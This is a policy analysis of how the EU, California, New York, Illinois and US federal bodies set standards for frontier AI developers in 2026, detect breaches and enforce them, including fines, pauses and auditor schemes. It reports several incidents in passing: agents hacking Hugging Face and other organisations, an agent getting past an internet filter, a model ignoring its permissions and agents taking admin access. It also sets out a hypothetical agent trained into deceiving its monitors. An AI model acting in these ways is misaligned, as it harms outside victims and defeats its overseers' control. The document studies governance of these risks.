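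On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Reuters, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026), reports that OpenAI paused internal Astra work that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026), reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The version that OpenAI began releasing two days later refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

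OpenAI applied its own standard here, even though customers received a less capable product as a result. The standard had a variable, a threshold and a response. But OpenAI wrote the definition, judged that Astra met it and decided which safeguards were enough to release the model anyway. The 2025 version also allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Like Anthropic's new policy, it makes the company's standard depend partly on the behaviour of its least careful competitor.

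Astra also reached the top of the scale, since the 2025 version has no level above Critical. The Code of Practice requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it would seem to need a new top tier for cybersecurity if it wants to rely on the Code for Astra.

### Rules and principles

A government that wanted to set more of the standard itself would have to decide how precise to make it. "Drive carefully" is a principle, while a speed limit of 50 is a rule. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines this choice for frontier AI, where a principle might require that models be safe and secure and a rule might require developers to test them with a particular protocol.

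Rules are cheaper to enforce, and they make it clear to companies what is required. However, they go out of date, and they encourage companies to meet the wording of a requirement rather than its purpose. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who isn't sure which precautions work, but they leave companies uncertain and are more expensive to enforce, because somebody has to decide what "safe" means in every case. A legislature can also choose something in between, and it can set precise requirements for security and general ones for evaluation.

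Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and moving towards rules as knowledge improves, provided that regulators and outside parties closely watch how companies apply the principles and that governments urgently build up their expertise. The recommendation also depends on seven assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that their incentives don't match the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. If these assumptions are wrong, they say, a more rule-based approach might be better.

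The European arrangement is fairly close to this. The Act states the principle, the Code adds some detail, and officials judge the result. California's law is harder to place between rules and principles. It has precise rules about paperwork, such as the 30 days, but not even a general principle that a model has to be safe enough to release. In its findings, the legislature says only that collective safety "will depend in part on" developers taking due care.

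New York's original prohibition was a principle of the kind Schuett and his colleagues had in mind. Hochul made the standard complaint about principles, and it was fair, since the law required companies to guess what a court would later consider unreasonable. But courts in ordinary negligence cases ask whether people took reasonable care, and companies in other dangerous industries manage to operate under that uncertainty.

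### Models and companies

A standard must also define whom it covers, and most frontier AI laws do so by the computing power used to train a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues for placing the duties on large companies instead.

Critics of computation thresholds mainly complain that training computation has become a poor proxy for danger. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by spending longer on each question, and a smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many larger models at mathematics and programming, although its training almost certainly used less computation than the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company can also run hundreds of small models together, each of which may fall below the threshold.

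Counting the operations is difficult too. Suppose the main training run takes 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and later refinement takes 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, for a total of 9.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just below California's threshold. If generating some of the training material with another model took 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, including them brings the total to 10.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the law applies. SB 53 counts refinement but doesn't mention operations used to generate training material. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several more puzzles, such as whether to count a failed run that the company had to restart.

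Measuring danger directly would avoid the need for a proxy, but it would give companies a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. Some risks also don't come from any particular model. A company might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or fail to stop a foreign government from stealing a valuable training method.

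Their sample trigger covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. These companies could have to report regularly on new capabilities in anything they were training, storing or using, so nobody would have to define what counts as a new model. A duty on the whole company could also cover the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which a duty that begins with a product launch does not.

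SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act already mix the two approaches. The 10<sup>26</sup> threshold identifies frontier models, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million need a framework, which must cover security and internal use as well as products. Revenue is an odd choice, because a start-up that raised $3 billion, spent it all on training and sold nothing would not need a framework in either state. The Carnegie paper's spending test would cover such a start-up.

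Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections. The first is that companies might split themselves up to stay below the limit. They reply that courts already know how to look through such arrangements, and that there are so few frontier developers that the trick would be obvious. The harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to small companies. They concede that their approach wouldn't be enough in that case, and say they don't have a very good answer for models behind the frontier. They also leave open what the covered companies should have to do, so the paper is more useful for deciding whom a standard applies to than what it should require.

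### How quickly the yardsticks wear out

The arsenic limit has lasted because arsenic is as poisonous now as it was twenty years ago. Tests of AI models stop being useful much sooner. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. About fourteen months after the launch, Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning that it could no longer measure progress.

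The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems in between. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), it reduced the set to 43 problems as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. A law that used the 2025 version as its standard would have needed amending even if AI had made no progress.

A model slightly better than Astra and one far better would both score close to 100 per cent on Tier 4. Tier 4 tests mathematics rather than danger, but tests of hacking or biology can saturate in the same way. Saturation needn't matter if the standard has a single threshold, since a gauge that stops at 20 micrograms still shows when water is over a limit of 10. It matters when the required precautions increase with capability, as they do in the Code and the companies' frameworks.

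The chairs of the Code's safety chapter expected some of this. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they recommended a regular review, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. The FrontierMath Tier 4 benchmark came out in the same month as the Code and stopped being a useful test well before a two-year review would have been due.

The Act's computing threshold is also becoming outdated. The chairs wrote the chapter for 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, look for measures other than computation, or make it easier for a company to show that its model isn't at the frontier. California plans to address the same problem by reviewing its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the reviewers can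 only recommend changes to the legislature.

### The defence of developer-written standards

Developers know more about their models than anyone in government. If, as Schuett and colleagues assume, safety practices are new and the people inventing them work at the companies, a civil servant writing detailed rules will either copy what the companies do or get it wrong. A bad rule could be worse than none, because staff who might have looked for an unfamiliar danger would spend their time checking for the one the rule requires.

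Companies can also act faster. OpenAI went from its first public warning about Astra to restricted access in under a month, while the Code took nine months to draft. The RAISE Act will first apply more than a year after Hochul signed it. Its amended version contains no capability threshold.

There is also a precedent in *enforced self-regulation*, which the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed in 1982. Each company writes its own safety rules, and the state punishes the company for breaking them. He thought such rules would fit each firm better than general ones and would be easier to update. A version of this governs North Sea oil platforms. After the Piper Alpha disaster, British law required every operator to write a safety case, a document that identifies the platform's major hazards and explains how the operator will control them.

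But under Braithwaite's proposal, the company sends its rules to the regulator, which can reject them if they are too weak. A North Sea operator likewise couldn't run its platform until the Health and Safety Executive had accepted the safety case. California's SB 53 makes a company's rules enforceable without anyone having approved them. Under the European Code, the AI Office receives the framework and can question it, but a company doesn't have to wait for the Office's approval before releasing a model. The precedent therefore supports letting developers draft their own rules only when a regulator has the final say.

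### Whether weak standards are the main problem

Standard setting is arguably the weakest component because better detectors and effectors would not make up for it. Even if California had an inspector at every desk in Anthropic and OpenAI and could fine them any amount, the inspectors could only check under SB 53 whether a company had kept its promises, lied, or failed to file something. A company that made weak promises and kept them would pass. Punishing broken promises but not weak ones also gives companies a reason to promise less, and Anthropic's change of policy shows that even a company with a reputation for caution will weaken a promise when keeping it would put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

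The best defence of these vague standards is that the tests are poor and nobody knows enough to do better, so detection has to improve first. Governments may be where the EPA was with PFAS when it made suppliers test for the chemicals, about a decade before it set limits. If they set a numerical limit for AI now, they might repeat the British experience with pesticides, where an extremely strict limit had little to do with harm and ministers spent years excusing breaches of it.

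That seems right about the numbers, but it doesn't explain why no official in California can reject a plainly inadequate framework. People can often recognise a bad safety plan long before they can define a good one. In the PFAS case, the EPA told suppliers which chemicals to look for and which laboratory methods to use, so that results from Ohio and Texas were comparable. Even before a state knows where to set a threshold for AI, its regulator could likewise choose a few tests for hacking and biological capabilities, require every large developer to run them in the same way, and replace them when they were no longer useful. Some companies would tune their models to the tests, much as the English ambulance services adjusted their response times, but the regulator could at least compare companies.

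## Effectors: what makes frontier AI developers change course

In August and September 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models, then shelved a release planned for October. No court or regulator is known to have ordered any of this. Some effector must have changed the company's behaviour, but it is harder to identify than a fine that makes a water supplier install a filter.

### Publicity, money, authority and direct action

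Governments have used nodality, or publicity, more freely on AI developers than Hood's other three resources. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced his investigation of OpenAI, then his subpoena, then his lawsuit. Announcements cost almost nothing, and they reach customers and investors as well as the company. A private message to one company can also work. In September 2025, OpenAI said staff at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had told it about two unknown security holes in ChatGPT Agent. It fixed them within one business day. But OpenAI wanted to close those holes, so it needed information rather than pressure.

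Governments could also use their purchasing power, for example by refusing to buy from a developer that won't admit auditors. The frontier AI laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois don't do this. Government contracts may also be too small to influence developers. In 2025, the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and OpenAI now reportedly takes in about that much in a day.

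Authority covers fines, orders and lawsuits. Direct action would mean officials intervening themselves, such as by switching off a computer cluster. None of the four laws provides for it. In the Hugging Face incident, the companies took all the direct action. OpenAI's staff stopped the test runs, and Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials.

### What the law allows

The European Commission has the widest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict its access to the European market and fine its provider (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). An evaluation can extend to the model's source code. If officials find a serious risk, they can require the provider to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can first offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

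The European Commission's *Article 101* page puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists four grounds: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request for information properly, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, and refusing access for an evaluation. The last three concern how the company treats the regulator, so the Commission can fine an uncooperative company without proving that its model is dangerous.

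American penalties are much smaller. Under SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026). The penalty applies if the developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a critical incident, or breaks its own safety framework.

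New York's legislature originally set the RAISE Act's maximum penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the 2026 amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same $1 million and $3 million maximums for Illinois' SB 315.

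| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information; no reported fine or market restriction |
| SB 53, California | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | No reported penalty |
| RAISE Act, New York | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | None; in force from 1 January 2027 |
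| SB 315, Illinois | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | None; in force from 1 January 2027 |

If an attorney general decides not to act, nobody else can collect these penalties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. In California, too, only the attorney general can seek the penalties, although covered whistleblowers can sue an employer that retaliates against them.

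Like New York, Illinois will generally bar a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the penalty for failing to file is at most $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). New York's daily figure is the same, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

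### How governments have used these powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most capable models got extra questions. ZDFheute's *KI-Modelle außer Kontrolle?* reports that the office had sent more than 30 requests by October.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 6 November the office sent both companies a second set of questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the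 companies had corrected their practices.

It's unclear whether this amounts to an investigation. Euronews called it one in October, but in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says that the first step is always a request for information and that investigations are also possible. This suggests the Commission had not yet opened a formal one.

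It might not get far if it did. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this puts the companies' testing out of reach. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory but is harder to defend for one that reaches another company's servers. Its wording may still protect OpenAI, especially for the research model that did most of the hacking, which OpenAI never meant to sell.

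Politics may also hold the Commission back. ZDFheute reports that officials are not discussing market bans, and that one told AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States affects enforcement. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which tests the main models, waited months for access because the US government had briefly stopped exports. The US order shows that a government with authority over the developers can restrict where a model goes, but it also made it harder for Europe to check the models.

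There have been accusations under California's SB 53 but no reported penalties. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a claim by the watchdog group the Midas Project that OpenAI released Astra without publishing the risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. If true, this would be the kind of broken commitment that SB 53 punishes.

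When Bonta sued in November, he relied on older laws. The title page of the California Department of Justice complaint cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes, not SB 53. The choice may have been partly about money. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation, but California courts have sometimes counted each misled customer as a separate violation. A million misled customers would then mean $2.5 billion in penalties, although the state would have to persuade a judge to count that way.

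Bonta's suit also asks a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, the Associated Press reports. SB 53's penalty clause offers neither remedy. Nuisance law has long let courts order factories to stop emitting fumes, and Bonta argues that poorly contained AI agents endanger the public in a similar way. Such orders could become the most powerful effector in any of these regimes, but a court must first accept his theory.

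California also has reasons to be careful with OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI-related venture capital, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. British ministers who owned the water suppliers were in a somewhat similar position, and they excused the suppliers' breaches for years. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, which weakens the comparison.

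### Whether a fine would deter

Economists who study crime often start with a condition for deterrence that goes back to Gary Becker's work in the 1960s:

*p* × *F* ≥ *g*.

Here *g* is what a company gains from breaking the rule, *F* is the fine, and *p* is the chance that a breach leads to the fine. Someone has to detect the breach, decide to act on it and win the case, so *p* is lower than the chance of detection.

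The fines are easiest to judge against a company's *run rate*, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In August 2026, The Business Times put OpenAI's at more than $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). Three per cent of $40 billion is $1.2 billion, whereas $1 million is about 13 minutes of revenue. At the end of September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a much higher figure of nearly $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). At $70 billion, 3 per cent is $2.1 billion and $1 million is about seven and a half minutes of revenue.

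Run rates are unaudited, and the Commission must instead use turnover, the amount a company took in over a financial year. For a company growing this fast, the difference is very large. ZDFheute calculates that 3 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 turnover is just under €400 million. If the $70 billion figure is right, OpenAI takes in that much in two or three days.

Suppose a company would gain €100 million by releasing a model before finishing the required safety tests. A $1 million fine can't deter it even if *p* is 1, because the company would still keep about €99 million. With a fine of €400 million, the condition holds if *p* is at least one in four. If the ceiling rose to $2.1 billion, *p* would need to be only about one in twenty. The potential gain will probably rise with revenue, so a percentage fine can grow roughly in line with it, while a fixed fine deters less each year.

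The Commission's record with social media suggests that even one in four may be optimistic. It has supervised large platforms under the Digital Services Act since 2023. By December 2026 it had made 20 preliminary findings of a breach and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The fines ranged from €120 million for X to €550 million for AliExpress. Three out of 20 is 15 per cent, and 15 per cent of €400 million is €60 million, less than the gain in the example. The comparison is crude, since several cases are still open and Meta ended one by changing how users report illegal content. The Commission argues that it wants better platforms rather than fines for their own sake.

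An American prosecutor could charge many violations at once. If each of the 80 or so known incidents at OpenAI were a separate violation of SB 53, the maximum penalty would be $80 million, or about ten hours of revenue at the higher run rate. The law defines an incident narrowly, so it is very unlikely that all of them would count.

Taking away a company's profits, as Bonta proposes, may also fail to deter it. If the company expects to lose exactly what it gained, *F* equals *g*, and the condition holds only when *p* is 1. A company that thinks it might escape would still come out ahead on average. An order to stop reduces *g* instead. If officials can withdraw a model a week after an unlawful release, the company gains only a week's advantage. The Commission's power to restrict a model may therefore deter more than its fines do, if companies believe it would use the power.

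### What developers stopped in 2026

In 2026, developers themselves announced the largest changes in their behaviour. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its *reinforcement learning*, which improves a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. The two-week pause, which Axios reported on 18 August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, covered training meant to prepare the latest models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

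By the end of July, Anthropic had found that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it wrote that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

OpenAI's second pause, in September, was wider and stopped all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools such as a web browser. Accounts of the cause differ. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, cites OpenAI's report that an agent in training had got past an internet filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. An Associated Press story links the pause to agents that had probed US government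 websites in the summer.

A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in the company's own tests.

| Announced or reported | What stopped | Who decided | What came before it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Some OpenAI reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run | OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack | After two weeks; the large run restarted on 28 August |
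| 31 August | Anthropic's outside hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Anthropic | Break-ins during tests | Training environments paused for several weeks; no reported date for the evaluations |
| By 25 September | Most other work with tools on OpenAI's strongest models | OpenAI | An agent's escape, or the probing of government websites | When OpenAI is confident in new safeguards; no reported end by early October |
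| 28 September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Failed internal tests | No reported release by early October |

In another case, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said publicly in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

By OpenAI's account, the pauses also led to some lasting changes. The Los Angeles Times reports that the company promised stronger controls on agents, more isolated places to test them and much more money for stopping misbehaviour quickly. Outsiders can't yet check how much of this it has done.

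### What pushed them

The timing suggests that formal legal demands did not cause the first pause. OpenAI announced it six days before the AI Office sent its first requests, and Alabama's subpoena came later still, though the company may have paused partly because it expected such demands. By the September pause, OpenAI was answering questions from several governments, so the law more plausibly influenced that decision. But no official is known to have ordered either pause, and OpenAI decided how long each would last.

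SB 53 may have had some effect on OpenAI's decision to restrict Astra, since the law punishes a developer that breaks its own framework. A $1 million penalty seems too small to explain the decision, though a company's lawyers may want to avoid an admitted breach whatever the fine.

Reputation is the usual alternative explanation. The attack on Hugging Face embarrassed OpenAI around the world while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. At the end of September, Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* gave the valuation the company was seeking. If one more incident took 1 per cent off that valuation, the owners would lose $14 billion on paper, far more than even the European fine.

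Yet neither customers nor investors seem to have punished the company much. The reported run rate rose from more than $40 billion in mid-August to nearly $70 billion six weeks later, and the proposed valuation was well above March's $852 billion. The two run rates may not measure quite the same thing, but there is no sign of a boycott. Companies that buy AI services often want the most capable agent, and an agent that can break into a well-defended company is very capable. Reputation may therefore have influenced the company mainly through fear of a worse incident.

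A developer may also have to compensate anyone its agents harm. Harshvardhan Pandit, an AI researcher quoted by ZDFheute, warns that when agents hack somebody, it isn't always clear whether the developer or the user is liable. Four members of the European Parliament from different parties want a law to settle this. The question is simpler in the summer's incidents because the developers were running the agents themselves. But a victim still has to find out whose agent it was, and Hugging Face could not do that from its own records.

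Staff could in principle stop a project faster than anyone else. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a catastrophic loss of control in the near future. But Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that even staff at AI companies feel powerless over the pace of change. The OpenAI employees' warnings may have made it easier for managers to justify a pause, though there is no direct evidence of this.

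The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was protecting itself. According to the complaint, swarms of its agents had also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company, which would give it reason to act without a regulator's order. GPT-6.1 Astra fits this explanation too, since a model that ignores its limits is a bad product as well as a dangerous one.

### The White House Accord and the Federal Trade Commission

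On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* reports that the agreement is voluntary and that no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

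The Accord can't have caused the pauses, because they all came before it. Its future use as an effector depends on embarrassment. A company that ignored its auditor would risk a public quarrel with President Trump, who in October named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. But on the day of the signing Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, so executives could reasonably conclude that he would object less to a missed audit than to a missed deadline.

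The Accord's best chance of changing behaviour is inside the companies. An auditor who reports a danger to a board committee is telling people who are legally responsible for the company, and they can't easily claim later that they didn't know. The OpenAI team that saw the message board in May had no such route to a committee, or didn't use it. Whether the committees help will depend on who sits on them and whether they can stop a training run.

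A broken promise under the Accord could also interest the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers and competition. The FTC treats a company's false public promises as deception, even if the company didn't have to make them. On 30 September, Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* reported that an official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation. Axios added that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the attack didn't prompt it.

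So far the investigation is a detector. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents and testimony, but no complaint or order against a developer over these incidents has become public. If the FTC does act, it will probably start with an order rather than a large fine, because it usually can't fine a company for a first act of deception. Facebook, for example, accepted an FTC order about privacy in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaking it. That was about 9 per cent of its revenue for the previous year and far more than the AI Act would allow. But the penalty came seven years after the order, and Facebook's share price rose when news of the settlement came out.

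### The case that the effectors are the weakest part

By December 2026, governments knew that agents from several developers had broken into other organisations, and they had OpenAI's technical report on the best-known case. Yet no public authority is known to have fined a developer, restricted a model or ordered anyone to stop a test over these incidents. Neither better information nor a stricter standard would have raised California's maximum penalty of $1 million, which a company could pay and carry on. Developers decided how long each pause lasted. Anthropic had already given up its promise to stop when its safeguards fell behind, and nothing prevents OpenAI from restarting when a rival gets ahead.

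On the other hand, developers did stop, quickly and at considerable expense, once they understood what had happened. OpenAI paused its most valuable work within days of one agent getting past a filter. British employers responded similarly once a test had found radon. On this view, the companies' own reasons for avoiding disaster are a strong effector that had lacked a signal to trigger it. The November lawsuit and the Commission's questions are also only weeks or months old, and a regime in its first months of enforcement will have imposed few penalties.

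The reply is convincing for dangers that threaten the developer as much as everyone else. It explains less about June, when OpenAI's on-call staff had received an alert and let the test continue. Radon was also cheap to fix, whereas holding back a frontier model for a few months could cost billions. The 2026 pauses don't show what a developer would do about a danger that mainly threatened other people, cost that much to remove and had not yet been reported in the press.

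## Divided responsibility and delay between the components

A regime can fail even when its detector, standard and effector each work well, because information has to travel between them. Outside the United States, they usually belong to different bodies. Scott points out that legislatures, agencies and courts are therefore unlikely to agree on what a regime is for. An agency, for example, has a budget and a list of priorities, while a standards organisation needs a text that its members, many of them companies, will accept. Each body can do its job properly while no one is responsible for making the three components work together.

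### What a handover does to a signal

Suppose an engineer at a large Californian developer discovers that an agent has been deceiving the company's monitoring, and that training had rewarded it for doing so. If this counts as a critical incident, the company has to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The company's lawyers write the short summary that the law requires, and the office may never learn that training rewarded the deception.

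The emergency office, which otherwise deals with wildfires and earthquakes, reads the summary to see whether anyone is in danger. If nobody is, it has no obvious reason to hurry. SB 53 allows but doesn't require it to pass the report to other agencies. If the report reaches the attorney general, his lawyers ask which duty the company broke and whether they can prove it. A judge would then ask whether the evidence fits the wording of the statute.

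The engineer wanted to know whether the company should stop training its models this way, but nobody considers that question after the first handover.

The last step also depends on other parties, as Scott notes that courts generally impose sanctions only when the monitoring body or a third party brings a case. Information also has to pass from enforcers back to those who set the standards. If the attorney general drops a case because the definition of an incident is too narrow, only the legislature can widen the definition, but legislators will have no judgment from the case to read.

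### Who holds each component

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| | European Union | California | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard setting | Parliament and member states (the AI Act); outside experts (the Code of Practice); developers (the thresholds) | Legislature (SB 53); developers (their own frameworks) | No statute; companies' voluntary agreements, including the White House Accord |
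| Detector | AI Office, through reports, requests and evaluations | Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports; attorney general, by subpoena | CAISI, if the developer agrees; FTC, by compulsory demand |
| Effector | European Commission, whose fines the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise | Attorney general, who has to persuade a court | FTC, mainly for deception and unfair competition; Commerce Department, for exports |

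The European arrangement has the fewest handovers between detector and effector, because the AI Office is part of the Commission. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) calls the office a "quasi-agency", since it has some practical freedom but no legal independence. An official who wants to fine an American developer therefore works for the same institution as the people who negotiate trade with the United States. Joining the components keeps the conflict between their aims but moves it inside one organisation, where outsiders are less likely to hear about it.

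The United States, which so often puts all three components in one agency, has no such agency for frontier AI.

### Bodies that can test but not compel

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute can find a dangerous flaw in a model and tell its developer, but they can't delay the release. Telling the developer was enough for the security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI wanted to fix anyway. If a developer disagreed with CAISI about a flaw, somebody would have to take the finding to a body with legal powers, and it isn't clear which one. The FTC could act if the developer had lied about the model, but it would have a much weaker case if the developer had been honest about a dangerous one.

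Companies show more to testers who can't punish them, which is a good reason to keep testing separate from penalties. Air safety in the United States works partly this way. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't order anyone to change anything. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, however, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, even if only to refuse. Nobody has a comparable duty to answer CAISI, and creating one would impose little burden.

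### Regulatory markets

A more radical proposal would hand most of the loop to companies that specialise in regulating. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments are bad at turning laws into technical requirements, and that leaving the job to industry lets unelected people decide how to trade efficiency against values such as fairness.

In this scheme, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions. It licenses private regulators that can show they will achieve this outcome, audits them, and requires regulated companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The private regulator chooses the methods. It might write rules and send inspectors, or build software that samples a bank's transactions automatically. It could also penalise violations.

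Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better tools than the public sector would build. One private regulator could also hold licences from many governments, so a developer wouldn't need a different inspector in every country. The scheme puts the detailed standards, the detector and the effector back in one organisation, and the government runs a second control loop to oversee the private regulators. This removes several handovers but adds one between the private regulator and the state.

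Companies would choose and pay their own regulators, which could make those regulators lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that packaged mortgages into bonds paid credit rating agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government's audits to prevent this. That could work for fraud, because fraudulent transactions are common enough to count. But if the required outcome is "no catastrophes", a strict regulator and a lenient one will have identical records until the first catastrophe. The market would also be tiny. The West has five main frontier developers, so a regulator that annoyed one of them could lose a fifth of its possible customers.

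Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every situation. Clark also works for Anthropic, which would presumably be one of the customers.

### California's voluntary version

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that adopt a small part of this idea. The main one (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an *independent verification organisation*, an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove an auditor, such as for misstatements in its reports or lapses in cybersecurity. It must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

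According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the bill's January text would have created a new AI Standards and Safety Commission. The final law instead gives the work to an existing agency.

The law doesn't require any developer to hire one of these auditors. But if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a company that expects lawsuits may find an audit worth paying for. Illinois does require audits, so much of the work for California-approved auditors may come from there.

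The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

To limit the conflict of interest, SB 813 lets an auditor charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate but bans fees that depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the auditor has any "operational or management dependence" on that company. These rules stop a developer from paying for a good result, but it can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

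Even an auditor that takes no fee can depend on the company it audits. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided free. The investigators used them to run a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. They had so little time that they probably needed some help from AI, but an auditor under SB 813 might do better to use a competitor's model.

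The scheme has a more basic gap as a detector. Each approved auditor has to send California an annual report on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding, but the law doesn't require it to report what it found. The state might therefore not learn that an auditor had discovered something alarming.

### Delay as a separate fault

In a shower with a long pipe, the water takes half a minute to respond to the tap. You turn up the heat, feel no change, turn it up again and then get scalded. Your skin detects the temperature accurately, you know what temperature you want, and the tap works, but each correction is based on a reading that is out of date by the time the water arrives.

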